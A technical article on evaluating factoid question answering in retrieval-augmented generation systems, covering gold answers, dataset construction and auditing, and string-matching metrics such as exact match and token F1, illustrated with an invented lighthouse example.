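# Evaluating factoid question answering in retrieval-augmented generation systems: metrics, gold answers and dataset design

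## What an evaluation of factoid answers measures and records

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component picks passages out of a collection of documents, and a language model writes an answer to a question from those passages. Organisations use RAG on collections that their staff consult often. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) gives financial disclosures, legal statutes and patent filings as typical cases.

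Many questions put to retrieval-augmented generation systems are factoid questions, which have a short, checkable answer such as a name, date, number or place. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* defines a factoid question as "a fact-based, short answer question" and gives the number of calories in a Big Mac as an example. To evaluate a system, an evaluator asks it a fixed set of these questions, compares each answer with a stored reference answer, and reports the share it got right, called its accuracy. Interpreting the accuracy requires some knowledge of how the system arrived at each answer, so the evaluator has to record more than the answers.

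### How a RAG system produces an answer

An invented example is the question *In what year did the Port Ellery lighthouse open?* The town, also invented, has an archive of a few thousand documents, including a harbour report that contains the sentence "Keepers first lit the lamp in March 1887."

As *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) sets out, developers split the documents into short passages, often called chunks, before anyone asks the question. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and the developers store the vectors in an index. When the question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too. The retriever selects the *k* passages closest to the question, where the developer sets *k*. (Other retrievers, such as BM25, rank passages by the words they share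 with the question.) Software joins an instruction, the question and the *k* passages into one prompt, and the generator, a language model, writes the answer, "The lighthouse opened in 1887."

*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) describes retrieval-augmented generation with two formulas. The retriever R takes a search query x and returns a set of passages, C = R(x). The generator G takes the instruction τ, the user's question q and the passages, and returns the answer, y = G(τ, q, C). The formulas separate x from q because a small model often rewrites the user's question before the search. C usually mixes passages that contain evidence with passages that do not, so the generator has to tell them apart even after a good search. C may also lack some of the evidence in the collection.

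Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained their system with the top 5 or 10 passages per question. Their generator, BART-large, had 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It processed the question with each passage separately, and the system combined the resulting probabilities. Most current systems put all the passages in a single prompt. For instance, the pipeline in *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) passes five passages to GPT-5 and instructs it to say so when they do not contain enough information to answer. The number of passages has barely changed since 2020, but generators have become much more capable. This matters for evaluation because a stronger generator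 can answer more questions without any passages.

### The basic terms, on one question

The gold answer is the answer that the dataset records as correct, here "1887". A dataset may list several gold answers for one question, such as "1887" and "March 1887". The gold passage is the passage that the dataset marks as containing the evidence, here the one from the harbour report.

The grader decides whether the system's answer is correct. It may be a string-matching rule, a trained classifier, a person, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that receives the question, the gold answers and the system's answer and returns a verdict. If the gold answer is "1887", a strict string-matching rule that rejects "in the spring of 1887" makes a false rejection, and a grader that accepts "1878" makes a false acceptance.

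The generator might also produce "1887" without the archive, because its training text happened to include a page about Port Ellery. Lewis and colleagues call the generator's parameters its parametric memory, in contrast to the index of documents, which anyone can replace without retraining the model. To measure what the generator can answer from this memory, the evaluator does a closed-book run, in which the generator gets the question and no passages. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which reports training models of up to about 11 billion parameters to answer questions from the question text alone. The closed-book prompt in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) asks only for the shortest correct answer.

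In a gold-context run, the evaluator bypasses the retriever and gives the generator the gold passages, here the harbour report. Some papers call this the oracle context. The retriever cannot have caused a wrong answer in that run.

### Where the practice came from

Evaluators have scored short answers in this way since 1999, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) added a question-answering track to its Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). NIST's *Overview* of that year's track describes it as the first large-scale evaluation of question answering that was not tied to one subject area. The most accurate systems found a correct response for more than two thirds of the questions. Simple word matching was adequate when a response could be up to 250 bytes long, but 50-byte responses needed more sophisticated processing.

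By 2004 the TREC rules required evidence as well as an answer. Voorhees reports that for each of 230 factoid questions, a system returned one answer and the identifier of a news document that supported it, or NIL if it found no answer in the collection. Two assessors independently graded each response as correct, incorrect, not exact or not supported, and a third person settled disagreements. A correct answer received "not supported", and did not count, if the cited document did not support it. The best run scored 77.0%, and the best run of the tenth-placed group scored 21.3%.

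This method needs people to judge every new answer. Reading comprehension, the task of answering questions about a given text, provided a way for a program to do the judging. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight each answer in the paragraph. They collected at least two more answers for each development and test question, and a program compared the system's answer with all of them. The system always received the right paragraph, so it did not have to search for it.

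Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, tested a system on SQuAD development questions with and without the paragraph each question was written about. Its answer exactly matched a gold answer for 69.5% of questions when it was given the paragraph, 49.4% when it was given only the article, and 27.1% when it had to search more than five million Wikipedia articles. Yet the retriever's top five articles included one containing the answer string for 77.8% of questions. Chen and colleagues attributed a large part of the drop to the questions themselves, because crowdworkers had written them while looking at one paragraph and some became ambiguous without it.

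Natural Questions avoided that problem by starting from what people had typed into Google. In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) turned it into an open-domain set, where the system must find the evidence itself. They kept the questions with answers of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words) and discarded the document that came with each one. Each item then had only a question and a set of acceptable answer strings, with 3,610 questions in the test portion. Items in this form can be used to score any system, with or without a retriever, so closed-book models and RAG could be compared on one scale. In the comparison by Lewis and colleagues, the best closed-book model scored 36.6% and the best RAG model 44.5%. However, the items no longer showed where the evidence was, information that later datasets have restored.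 *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) uses one such dataset, MultiHop-RAG, in which every answerable question comes with two to four facts, each with its source article and exact words.

### Why one accuracy figure is ambiguous

If the system answers "1887" and the grader marks it correct, the generator may have taken the year from the harbour report, produced it from parametric memory, or guessed it, perhaps because 1887 was the only year in any of the passages. Lewis and colleagues found that when none of the retrieved documents contained the answer, their system still answered 11.8% of Natural Questions correctly. In *NanoKnow* (2026), closed-book accuracy rose with model size across a family of small language models. Every model also improved when given a passage containing the answer, but the relative gain was smaller for larger models.

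If the answer is "1902" and the grader marks it wrong, the fault may lie in the retriever, the generator or the test. The retriever may have missed the harbour report, or the generator may have had the report in its prompt and taken a year from another passage. *T²-RAGBench* (2025) examined 1,583 errors that generators made when given the gold context. About 6% traced to a faulty rewording of the question by the dataset's makers, and about 5% to an unclear original question. The lighthouse question is also unclear, since a lighthouse might "open" when builders finish the tower or when keepers first light the lamp.

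The grader can distort the figure much more than that. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) graded answers to 301 Natural Questions items from InstructGPT, a 2022 model, which answered without passages. Its accuracy was 12.6% by exact string matching and 71.4% according to human judges. Many evaluators have since moved to LLM judges, which recognise differently worded answers, but their verdicts depend on the instructions they are given. The judge prompt in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* resolves doubtful cases in favour of any response that contains a gold answer. That prevents many false rejections, but it could also let through a hedged answer such as "either 1887 or 1902".

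A single accuracy score does not show whether the retriever or the generator is the weaker component. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) expresses the chance of a right answer through retrieval as P_ret × P_gen, where P_ret is the chance that the retriever returns the right passages and P_gen is the chance that the generator answers correctly from them. If the retriever succeeds on 90% of questions and the generator answers correctly on 70% of those, the result is 63%. The result is also 63% if the retriever succeeds on 70% and the generator on 90%, but then the retriever is the component that needs improvement.

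A system can also answer from the generator's memory when the search fails. If m is the chance that such an answer is right, total accuracy is P_ret × P_gen + (1 − P_ret) × m. For example, one system might find the right passages for 80% of questions, answer 90% of those correctly and have an m of 10%. Another might find them for only 60%, also answer 90% of those correctly, and have an m of 50% because its generator is larger. Both would score 74%. On a private archive that was never in any training data, m would fall to about zero, and the systems would score about 72% and 54%. An evaluator who had seen only the 74% scores would have had no reason to expect this difference.

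Banerjee and colleagues make the same complaint about scoring answers alone, and they ask the model to cite the lines that support its answer, much as TREC did in 2004. Even without citations, an evaluator can distinguish most of these cases by measuring the retriever and the generator separately, if the dataset and each run's log contain the necessary fields.

### What each test item holds and what each run logs

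| Where | Field | Lighthouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Test item | Question | In what year did the Port Ellery lighthouse open? |
| Test item | Gold answers | 1887; March 1887 |
| Test item | Gold passages | Harbour report, passage 12; town history, passage 40 |
| Test item | Date | Answer checked on 1 June 2026 |
| Test item | Question type | Asks for a date; one passage is enough; answerable |
| Run log | Retrieved passages, in order | 1. tourist leaflet, passage 3; 2. harbour report, passage 12; and so on |
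| Run log | Prompt | The full text that the generator received |
| Run log | Raw answer | "The lighthouse opened in 1886." |
| Run log | Grade | Incorrect, with the name and version of the grader |

The gold answers form a list because one string rarely covers every acceptable reply. Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021) report in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* that even five answers from five annotators were often not exhaustive. The gold passages also need a list, because the same fact can appear in more than one passage. Cho and Lee measured how many facts in a collection also appear in another passage, and found 1.4% in a Wikipedia sample but 63.2% in a set of company filings. If the town history also gives 1887 but the item lists only the harbour report, a retriever that returns the town history is wrongly scored as having failed.

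The date matters because some answers change over time, such as the name of the lighthouse's present keeper. Min and colleagues built new test questions by the same procedure as Natural Questions but had annotators answer them slightly later, in early 2019. The baseline systems, which relied on older text, were slightly less accurate on the new questions. The version of the document collection is also worth recording.

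Recording each question's type lets the evaluator break the score down by type, which is useful because some types are much easier than others. The simple model that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested on SQuAD scored 72.1% on dates and 31.2% on verb phrases by a measure of word overlap, so a different mix of questions could have changed the same model's average. The type should also show whether the collection contains an answer. NIST's *2003 QA Main Task* page lists thirty questions for which the correct response was NIL.

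The order of the passages in the run log shows how close the retriever came to supplying the right one. The pipeline in *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) passes five passages to the generator but saves the top twenty to a file. If the harbour report is at rank seven, a larger *k* would have included it. The evaluator also needs the full prompt. In a demonstration with six questions, *AuditKIT* (2026) reports that answer scores changed when the question moved from after the passages to before them, while the retrieval scores, which don't depend on the prompt, stayed the same.

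If an evaluation records the raw answers as well as the grades, the answers can be graded again later. Kamalloo and colleagues added the answers their human judges had accepted to the gold lists and recomputed the accuracy of all twelve systems without running any of them again. In the lighthouse run, the raw answer and the passage list suggest that the generator made the error, because the retriever had supplied the harbour report, which was second in the prompt, and the generator still answered 1886. If the leaflet turns out to say that builders finished the tower in 1886, the evaluator should recheck the wording of the question before attributing the error to the generator.

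## Writing the questions and the gold answers

The word "open" in the lighthouse question is unclear, and no grader can fix that, so it is better to reword the question. "In what year did keepers first light the lamp of the Port Ellery lighthouse?" has one answer, and the harbour report contains it. If the evaluator instead added 1886, the year when builders may have finished the tower, to the gold answers, the item would accept a year that the generator took from the tourist leaflet by mistake.

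### Writing a question with one checkable answer

In 2024, OpenAI published SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that test what language models know without searching. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules that the SimpleQA annotators followed. Most of these rules also suit a RAG test set.

The annotator starts by narrowing the question until only one answer fits. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" could have the answer "Chicago" or "the law firm Sidley & Austin", so the rules required "which city" or "which company". Annotators also had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, 2019) describes similar conventions in quiz competitions, whose style guides tell writers to name the type of answer early in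 the question and to add notes such as "month and year required". A question with a numeric answer needs to specify the unit and sometimes the method of measurement, since the driving distance between two cities differs from the flying distance.

Next, the annotator checks that the answer will stay the same. Meredith's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* may change with each new season, so a SimpleQA question about this has to name the season. Wei and colleagues thought that adding "as of 2023" would make the questions contrived, so they did not let annotators do it. An evaluator of a RAG system has less reason to avoid such wording, because staff do ask who held a post on a certain date, and an archive often holds several dated versions of the same document.

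The annotator also records the evidence for each answer. For SimpleQA this was a link to a web page. For a RAG test set it should be a passage in the collection, because a question about a fact found only elsewhere tests the generator's memory.

A second person then answers the question without seeing the first answer. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if the two answers agreed and the second annotator judged that the answer was indisputable and would not change. They also required the two annotators' sources to include at least two different websites, which is hard to match in a private archive, where one report may be the only source. The second person can still search the archive from the question alone. Someone who starts from the gold passage will probably read the question as its writer meant it and miss other readings.

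Software can do some of the checking earlier. Wei and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to flag questions with missing units, answers that change over time or multiple answers, and sent those questions back for revision. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger add the play test, a check borrowed from quizzes in which a dataset's creators answer its questions themselves and keep score.

### What SimpleQA's checks missed

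After these steps, Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 of the questions to a third annotator. An automatic grader marked 56 of the annotator's answers wrong. Manual review found that 15 of the 56 were correct, and that in another 13 the annotator had answered incompletely or misread a source. The other 28 were due to faults in the dataset, so Wei and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 3%. Some of the faulty questions were ambiguous. Some had answers on which reputable sources disagreed, as two websites do on the date when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Others had more than one correct answer. For example, the Pacific National Exhibition showed John Lennon's painted Rolls-Royce in both 2014 and 2015.

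This estimate depends on the third annotator disagreeing with a wrong gold answer. Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the questions, so an error there could have misled all three people.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, reviewed the dataset again at Google and reduced it to 1,000 questions.

| Reason for removing questions | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
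| Shared a source page with another question | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Too similar in meaning to another question | 224 | 2,871 |
| Too many words in common with another question | 207 | 2,664 |
| Source's publisher restricts use by AI developers | 809 | 1,855 |
| Too many questions of the same answer type or topic | 637 | 1,218 |
| Ambiguous, or sources conflict (answers other than numbers) | 101 | 1,117 |
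| Sources conflict by more than 5% (numbers) | 44 | 1,073 |
| Too easy for the leading models | 73 | 1,000 |

Only 145 of the 3,326 removals concerned ambiguity or conflicting sources. Repetition accounted for far more. For instance, 119 of the original questions asked when a municipality in Colombia was founded, so a model weak on this one subject could have lost up to 2.7 percentage points.

However, Haas and colleagues looked for conflicts only among the last 1,218 questions and removed 145 of them, or 12%, about four times the earlier estimate. Part of the gap probably arose because, when choosing among similar questions, they had preferred ones that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. A question with a wrong gold answer is especially likely to meet that condition. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger had warned in 2019 that annotation errors tend to fall on the hard questions that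 decide which system ranks first. Evaluators who select questions for difficulty should therefore check the gold answers both before and after selection.

Haas and colleagues also repaired items that they kept. They corrected some answers, fixed gold dates that were more or less precise than the question required, and replaced or deleted dead and irrelevant source links. For numbers, they added an acceptable range to the gold answer. Of 201 numeric answers, 89, mostly small counts, had to match exactly. Another 84 got a margin of about 1%, and 12 very large quantities got about 5%. The other 16, such as codes, were not real quantities. The gold answer for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282 with a range of 8,199 to 8,365, so a reply of 8,333 now counts as correct. With the ranges in place, the combined score of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5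 to 58.4.

These margins suit a model that answers from memory. A RAG system is given the document, so it should be able to copy the figure exactly. One of the ranges, for visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, runs from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so a figure that the generator took from the wrong year's report could be marked correct. The range for a RAG item should be no wider than the differences between the documents in the collection.

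### Questions that break a single gold answer

**Ambiguous references.** Natural Questions, a dataset built from Google searches, contains the question "what year did the us hockey team won the olympics", with the gold answers 1960 and 1980. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger point out that the men's ice hockey team won in those years. The women's team won in 1998 and 2018, and field hockey is also an Olympic sport. A question writer can avoid this ambiguity by specifying "men's ice hockey".

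An evaluator who wants to keep the users' own wording can make the distinction in the gold answers instead. For *AmbigQA* (2020), annotators searched Wikipedia for every answer to a question that they could find, and paired each one with a version of the question that it answers. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (2024) gives the example "Where is the telephone area code 571 located?", which might mean the counties, the cities or a general area. One of the rewritten versions specifies the cities. *Answering Ambiguous Questions via Iterative Prompting* (2023) gives an average of 2.2 answers per question in AmbigQA, compared with 1.0 in Natural Questions, from which AmbigQA took its questions.

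**Facts that change.** The question "Who goes to the big 12 championship game" has a new answer in most years. The writer can name the season in the question. If users ask for the current answer, the evaluator can keep the question as it is, record the date the answer was last confirmed, and confirm it again before each run.

**Several valid answers.** *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates questions with incompatible readings from questions with one reading and many compatible answers, and divides the second kind into finite and unbounded answer sets. Questions with incompatible readings need rewriting. When the answer set is finite, as with the cities that use an area code, the dataset should list every member, and the question should make clear whether the system must give one ("Name one city ...") or all of them. When the set is unbounded, no list can be complete, so the question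 does not belong in a factoid test.

**Different levels of detail.** Suppose the archive records a fire at the Port Ellery chapel in 1524, and the question is "When did the chapel burn down?" The answer "the 16th century" is correct but much less precise than the gold answer, "1524". Asking "In what year" instead of "When" settles most such cases. The evaluator also needs a rule for answers that are more precise than the gold answer. A sensible rule accepts "May 1524" if the evidence supports the month. Places raise the same problem, since "Pawtucket" and "Rhode Island" are both correct answers to "Where did the industrial revolution begin in the United States?"

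Quiz writers specify in writing which answers to accept. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger quote a question whose answer is "potential energy". In a note, the writer instructs the moderator to accept specific types such as electrical potential energy, to request a more specific answer if a player says only "energy", and to reject "potential" alone. An automatic grader cannot request a more specific answer, but a test item can list rejected answers alongside accepted ones.

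**False premises.** One SimpleQA question is who was governor of Assam from 16 February 1949 to 27 May 1949, and the gold answer is Sri Prakasa. One model named Sri Prakasa but said he served until 27 May 1950. When Haas and colleagues graded this kind of reply ten times with the original grader, the verdicts often differed, so they instructed the grader to ignore corrections to the question. Evaluators can also prevent the problem by checking every detail of the question, as well as the answer, against the evidence. Questions with a deliberately false premise are useful too, but they need a label because the correct response is to reject the premise.

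### Why gold lists missed correct answers in EfficientQA

The EfficientQA competition measured how often these faults matter when questions come from real users. Its organisers scored each system's answers by exact match with up to five gold answers per question, then had three human raters mark them definitely correct, possibly correct (right on some reading of the question) or definitely incorrect. The accuracy of one leading system, FB Hybrid, was 53.9% by exact match, 67.4% when definitely correct answers counted, and 79.9% when possibly correct ones counted too.

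Min and colleagues then analysed a sample of 50 questions on which raters had accepted an answer that matched nothing in the gold list. The table lists the main causes for each of the two ratings.

| Why the answer missed the gold list | Example | Definitely correct | Possibly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | "about 930 BCE", "around 930 BCE" | 60% | 22% |
| Ambiguous person or event | A film character, or the actress who played her | 20% | 20% |
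| Different level of detail | "7 October 1982", "October 1982" | 14% | 6% |
| Open-ended question | A city in the US Midwest | 6% | 4% |
| Gold answer is wrong | Universal Studios as a theme park: 1965, should be 1964 | 2% | 6% |
| Unclear type of answer | An episode's title, or the date it aired | 0% | 20% |
| Answer depends on the date | The teams in this year's championship game | 0% | 18% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one question can receive several kinds of answer, and the possibly correct column also had four rarer causes. With 50 questions, 2% is one question. The sample contains only questions for which people accepted at least one system's answer, so it cannot show how many gold answers in the whole dataset are wrong.

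A better list of accepted wordings would have been enough to match most of the definitely correct answers, but most of the possibly correct ones came from faults in the question. Min and colleagues also tested only the questions that no rater had found ambiguous and that most of the original annotators could answer, which made up 51.5% of the set. On those questions, the gap between FB Hybrid's strict and lenient accuracy fell from 12.5 points to 2.9.

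Gaps in gold answer lists affect some systems more than others. In the group limited to 500 megabytes, the UCLNLP-FB system beat NAVER's by exact match, 33.4% to 32.1%, but NAVER's system won by the raters' stricter standard, 42.2% to 39.4%.

Pairs of raters agreed 85.7% of the time on whether an answer was definitely correct, but only 61.3% of the time on whether a question was ambiguous. A reviewer's opinion that a question looks clear is therefore weak evidence that it is. This is a good reason to have a second person answer each question, since a different answer is evidence of ambiguity.

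### Building and repairing the list of gold answers

A poor list of gold answers can distort a comparison between systems. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger examined 100 SQuAD questions on which a newer system had beaten an older one. The newer system led by almost four points overall, but about two thirds of the 100 wins were spurious. In 56 cases the two answers were essentially the same, in 7 the gold list lacked a valid alternative, and in 5 the question was bad.

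Wikipedia is a convenient source of aliases for names, because it has redirects (alternative titles that lead to the same article) and links between its language editions. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, used both for a set of 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, each with a question in Arabic and one in English. In a pilot with 200 English questions, adding the aliases raised the number a model appeared to know from 6 to 30. Where Wikipedia had no aliases, they used a language model excluded from the evaluation to write other forms of the gold answer. They told it not to answer the question itself, which should keep its own guesses out of the list. Aliases can also make a grader accept wrong answers. Among the facts with aliases from Wikipedia, 3.1% had a name that might also belong to something else.

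Aliases do not help when a correct answer is not just another name for the gold answer. For these cases the evaluator can pool answers, as Kamalloo and colleagues did when they regraded Natural Questions:

1. Run several different systems on the questions and collect every distinct answer.
2. Set aside the answers that match the gold list.
3. Have people judge the others against the evidence, without telling them which system produced which answer.
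4. Add the accepted answers to the list, and store the rejected ones so that nobody has to judge them again.
5. Regrade all the systems with the new list.

Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025), in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, repaired a whole dataset in much this way, and also rechecked the original gold answers. QUEST-LOFT has 100 questions that call for lists of books or films, such as "Crime novels set in Japan", and a collection with text about 328 candidates. They pooled the original gold answers with the answers of every system they tested. They then checked each candidate against the dataset's passages, the full Wikipedia page and other websites, and labelled it a match, debatable or not a match. Before scoring, they deleted the debatable answers from the gold list and from each system's answer, so that those answers neither raised nor lowered any score.

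An earlier study reported that a RAG system found all the gold answers for 35% of these questions. Scales and colleagues reran the method, scored it with the repaired lists and got 55%. They conclude that a third or more of the apparent errors came from wrong or debatable gold answers. The true share may be somewhat smaller, because they also merged passages from the same Wikipedia page, which made the task easier. The repair was so extensive that 12 of the 100 questions no longer have any answer that clearly matches.

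The usual objection to pooling is that it favours the systems in the pool. Scales and colleagues treat any answer outside their pool as wrong, and the pooled systems all ran on Gemini 1.5 models. If a newer model finds a valid novel that none of those systems proposed, its score falls. The collection has only 328 candidates, so few valid answers are likely to be missing. With an open collection of thousands of documents, it is much harder to be sure of that.

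An evaluator can estimate the size of this bias by taking each system in turn, removing the gold answers that only it contributed, and scoring it again. The drop in accuracy approximates the penalty that a new system would suffer. To correct the bias, people can judge a new system's unmatched answers, add the correct ones to the gold answers, and regrade every system before comparing them. This takes little work for a team that tests successive versions of its own system, since each version adds only a few new answers, but it is much harder for a public leaderboard. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger suggest that all teams submit at the same time, see the questions and answers, and protest against rulings before anyone computes the scores. This requires a new test set every year.

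### Questions from users, annotators and models

Real users' questions show what people want to know and how they ask it, but they are often unclear. *AmbigQA* reports that annotators agreed on the answer to only 49.2% of the open-domain Natural Questions test items, in large part because of ambiguity. When Min and colleagues picked questions for a live match between question-answering systems and teams of quiz players, they left out those that were overly ambiguous or depended on the date. A filtered set gives fairer scores, but it no longer represents the questions that the system will get. An evaluator with access to search logs can store each user's question with a clarified version and report the accuracy on each.

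Annotators can follow rules, and the SimpleQA procedure produced fairly clean items. But annotators already know the answer and usually have the document open, so their questions may not resemble anything a user would type. They also tend to repeat themselves. Haas and colleagues blame badly designed incentives for the groups of near-identical questions in SimpleQA, many of which seemed to come from the same person. Limiting the number of questions per document and per annotator would prevent much of this repetition.

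A language model can write far more questions from documents than a team of people could. The 791,060 facts of Aijaz and colleagues cover 13 subject areas and every level of popularity, including subjects that hardly anyone looks up. But a model makes different mistakes from human writers. For example, 4,070 of the Arabic questions and 876 of the English ones contained their own gold answers, and the grader had to disregard such matches.

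Generating questions from a template is riskier. QUEST, the source of QUEST-LOFT, combined the names of Wikipedia categories automatically, and people checked the results. One question asks for NBC films that are about ideologies and set in outer space. Its gold answer was *Undercover with the KKK*, which Scales and colleagues removed.

For a company's own archive, the search log is the best starting point if there is one. Generated questions can cover document types that the log barely covers, provided that a person independently answers a sample of them. Each test item should include the source of its question, so that the evaluator can report accuracy separately for each source.

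### Auditing gold answers against the evidence

An audit checks whether the stored evidence supports each gold answer in a sample of finished items. Aijaz and colleagues sampled 1,500 gold answers across subject areas and levels of popularity. They gave an LLM judge each question, its gold answer and the sentence the answer came from, and asked whether that sentence alone supported the answer, contradicted it or was insufficient. The judge found no contradictions. When *n* checks find no errors, the upper limit of the true error rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*, here 3/1,500, or 0.2%.

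In 12.1% of cases the sentence was insufficient. In the lighthouse item, for example, "Keepers first lit the lamp in March 1887" does not identify the lighthouse. The gold answer is right, but the stored evidence has to include the heading or the preceding sentence.

The 0.2% limit does not mean that these items are cleaner than SimpleQA's, with its 3%. Contradictions should be rare here because another model had written each question and answer from the same article, and an LLM judge had already checked every fact against its evidence. This kind of audit also cannot detect an ambiguous question or a mistake in Wikipedia, whereas the third annotator in the SimpleQA check started from the question alone and could find ambiguity and conflicts between sources.

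*WorkSurface-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that search company data, combines the two approaches. A program confirms that each of the 601 document-based items has an exact evidence passage, and reruns the database queries behind another group of items to see whether they still return the gold answer. Anyone can repeat this check whenever the collection changes. Three people then reviewed the same 200 items for faults that a program would miss, such as unnatural wording, ambiguity and clues that give the answer away. All 200 passed by majority vote, and the three reviewers agreed on every point for 192 of them.

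Reviewing only suspicious items finds more faults per hour. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test on Islamic scholarship, ran language models on a draft of the dataset and used the results to select 462 questions for experts to recheck. The experts reworded 82 questions and revised 78 gold answers. Such a selection cannot give an error rate for the whole dataset, because it may miss questions where the models gave the same wrong answer as the dataset. Estimating that rate also requires checking a random sample.

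After each correction to the gold answers, the evaluator should give the dataset a new version number and regrade the stored raw answers of every earlier system, because scores on the old gold answers are not comparable with scores on the new ones.

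## Scoring answers by matching strings

Once a question has gold answers, the evaluator needs a grader to compare them with the system's answer. One option is a string rule, a short program that compares the letters or words of the two texts. It uses less compute than any other grader, almost none, and always gives the same result for the same pair. But it does not account for meaning, so it treats "EPA" and "Environmental Protection Agency" as different strings.

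### Normalising the text

The program first normalises both texts, which removes differences that nobody cares about, such as capital letters and full stops. Most evaluators follow the method that Rajpurkar and colleagues used for SQuAD. The Python version in *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) has four steps:

1. Change all letters to lower case.
2. Delete punctuation marks.
3. Delete the articles "a", "an" and "the".
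4. Reduce every run of spaces to one space.

"The Port Ellery Lighthouse." and "port ellery lighthouse" then become the same string.

These deletions sometimes remove part of the answer. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a set of Indonesian questions about clinical nutrition, inherited the rule that deletes English articles, which turns "vitamin A" into "vitamin". Of its 911 gold answers, 67 contain a standalone "a". Deleting punctuation also makes 3.97 and 39.7 count as the same answer, because both become "397". If the gold answers include measurements, the program should compare the values as numbers before it deletes anything.

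Scripts also differ in small ways. The *FlowSteer* (2026) script keeps hyphens in compound words. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that "93.5%" failed to match the gold answer "93.5", although the four steps above would have deleted the percent sign.

Normalisation can reduce an entire answer to an empty string, as it does with the name of the English band The The. In *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (2026), an empty string scores 1 only if the other string is also empty. *SAGE-QA* (2026) uses the raw text to decide whether a response is an abstention, so that normalisation cannot turn a real answer into a refusal.

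### Four matching rules

**Exact match** gives 1 if the normalised answer is identical to any of the normalised gold answers, and 0 otherwise.

**Token F1** gives partial credit for shared words. The program splits the answer and the gold answer into tokens at the spaces and counts the tokens they share. Precision, P, is that count divided by the number of tokens in the answer, and recall, R, is that count divided by the number of tokens in the gold answer. F1 = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if the two share no tokens. If there are several gold answers, the program calculates F1 for each and keeps the highest. Chinese text has no spaces between words, so *Rank4Gen* (2026) counts characters instead.

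**Containment** gives 1 if a gold answer appears anywhere inside the system's answer.

**Regular-expression matching** replaces the gold answer with a pattern that matches many acceptable strings. For the date June 29, 2007, the pattern `(june 29,?|29 june) 2007|29/0?6/2007` matches five ways of writing it. The program should lower-case the answer and apply the pattern before deleting punctuation, because the pattern includes slashes.

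Suppose the gold answer is "EPA" and the system answers "Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)". The system's answer has four tokens, one of which matches the only token in the gold answer. P is 1/4 and R is 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.25 × 1 / 1.25 = 0.4. The table shows how the first three rules score this and other pairs.

| Gold answer | System's answer | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment |
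|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Yes | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| June 29, 2007 | June 29, 2008 | No | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| June 29, 2007 | 29/6/2007 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1995 | 1994, not 1995 | No | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Vitamin A | Vitamin | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The wrong date gets a higher token F1 than the correct one. "June 29, 2008" shares two of its three tokens with the gold answer, while "29/6/2007" becomes the single token "2962007" once its slashes are removed and shares none. Average F1 therefore doesn't measure the share of correct answers. A system that gave the right month and day but the wrong year for every such date would score 67%. Counting answers as correct when their F1 passes a threshold doesn't solve this, because a threshold of 0.5 accepts the wrong date and rejects the correct answer about the EPA.

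Containment allows extra words but ignores their meaning, so it accepts "1994, not 1995" when the gold answer is "1995". It also accepts a list of guesses that includes the gold answer. Unless the program compares whole tokens, it will find the gold answer "12" inside "1912". A regular expression has the same weaknesses if the program searches for the pattern anywhere in the answer.

Evaluators sometimes use these names for different metrics. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) uses "exact match" for a containment rule. *Rank4Gen* averages the scores over the gold answers instead of keeping the highest. If the gold answers are "1887" and "March 1887", the reply "1887" then gets an exact-match score of 0.5, so adding a valid alternative can lower the score of a correct reply. A published score should come with its formula or, better,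 the scoring script.

### How far string scores differ from human verdicts

People do not score 100% under these rules either. Rajpurkar and colleagues graded one annotator's SQuAD answers against those of the others and got 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". *Quasar* (2017) reports that human testers lost marks for entering "0" instead of "zero".

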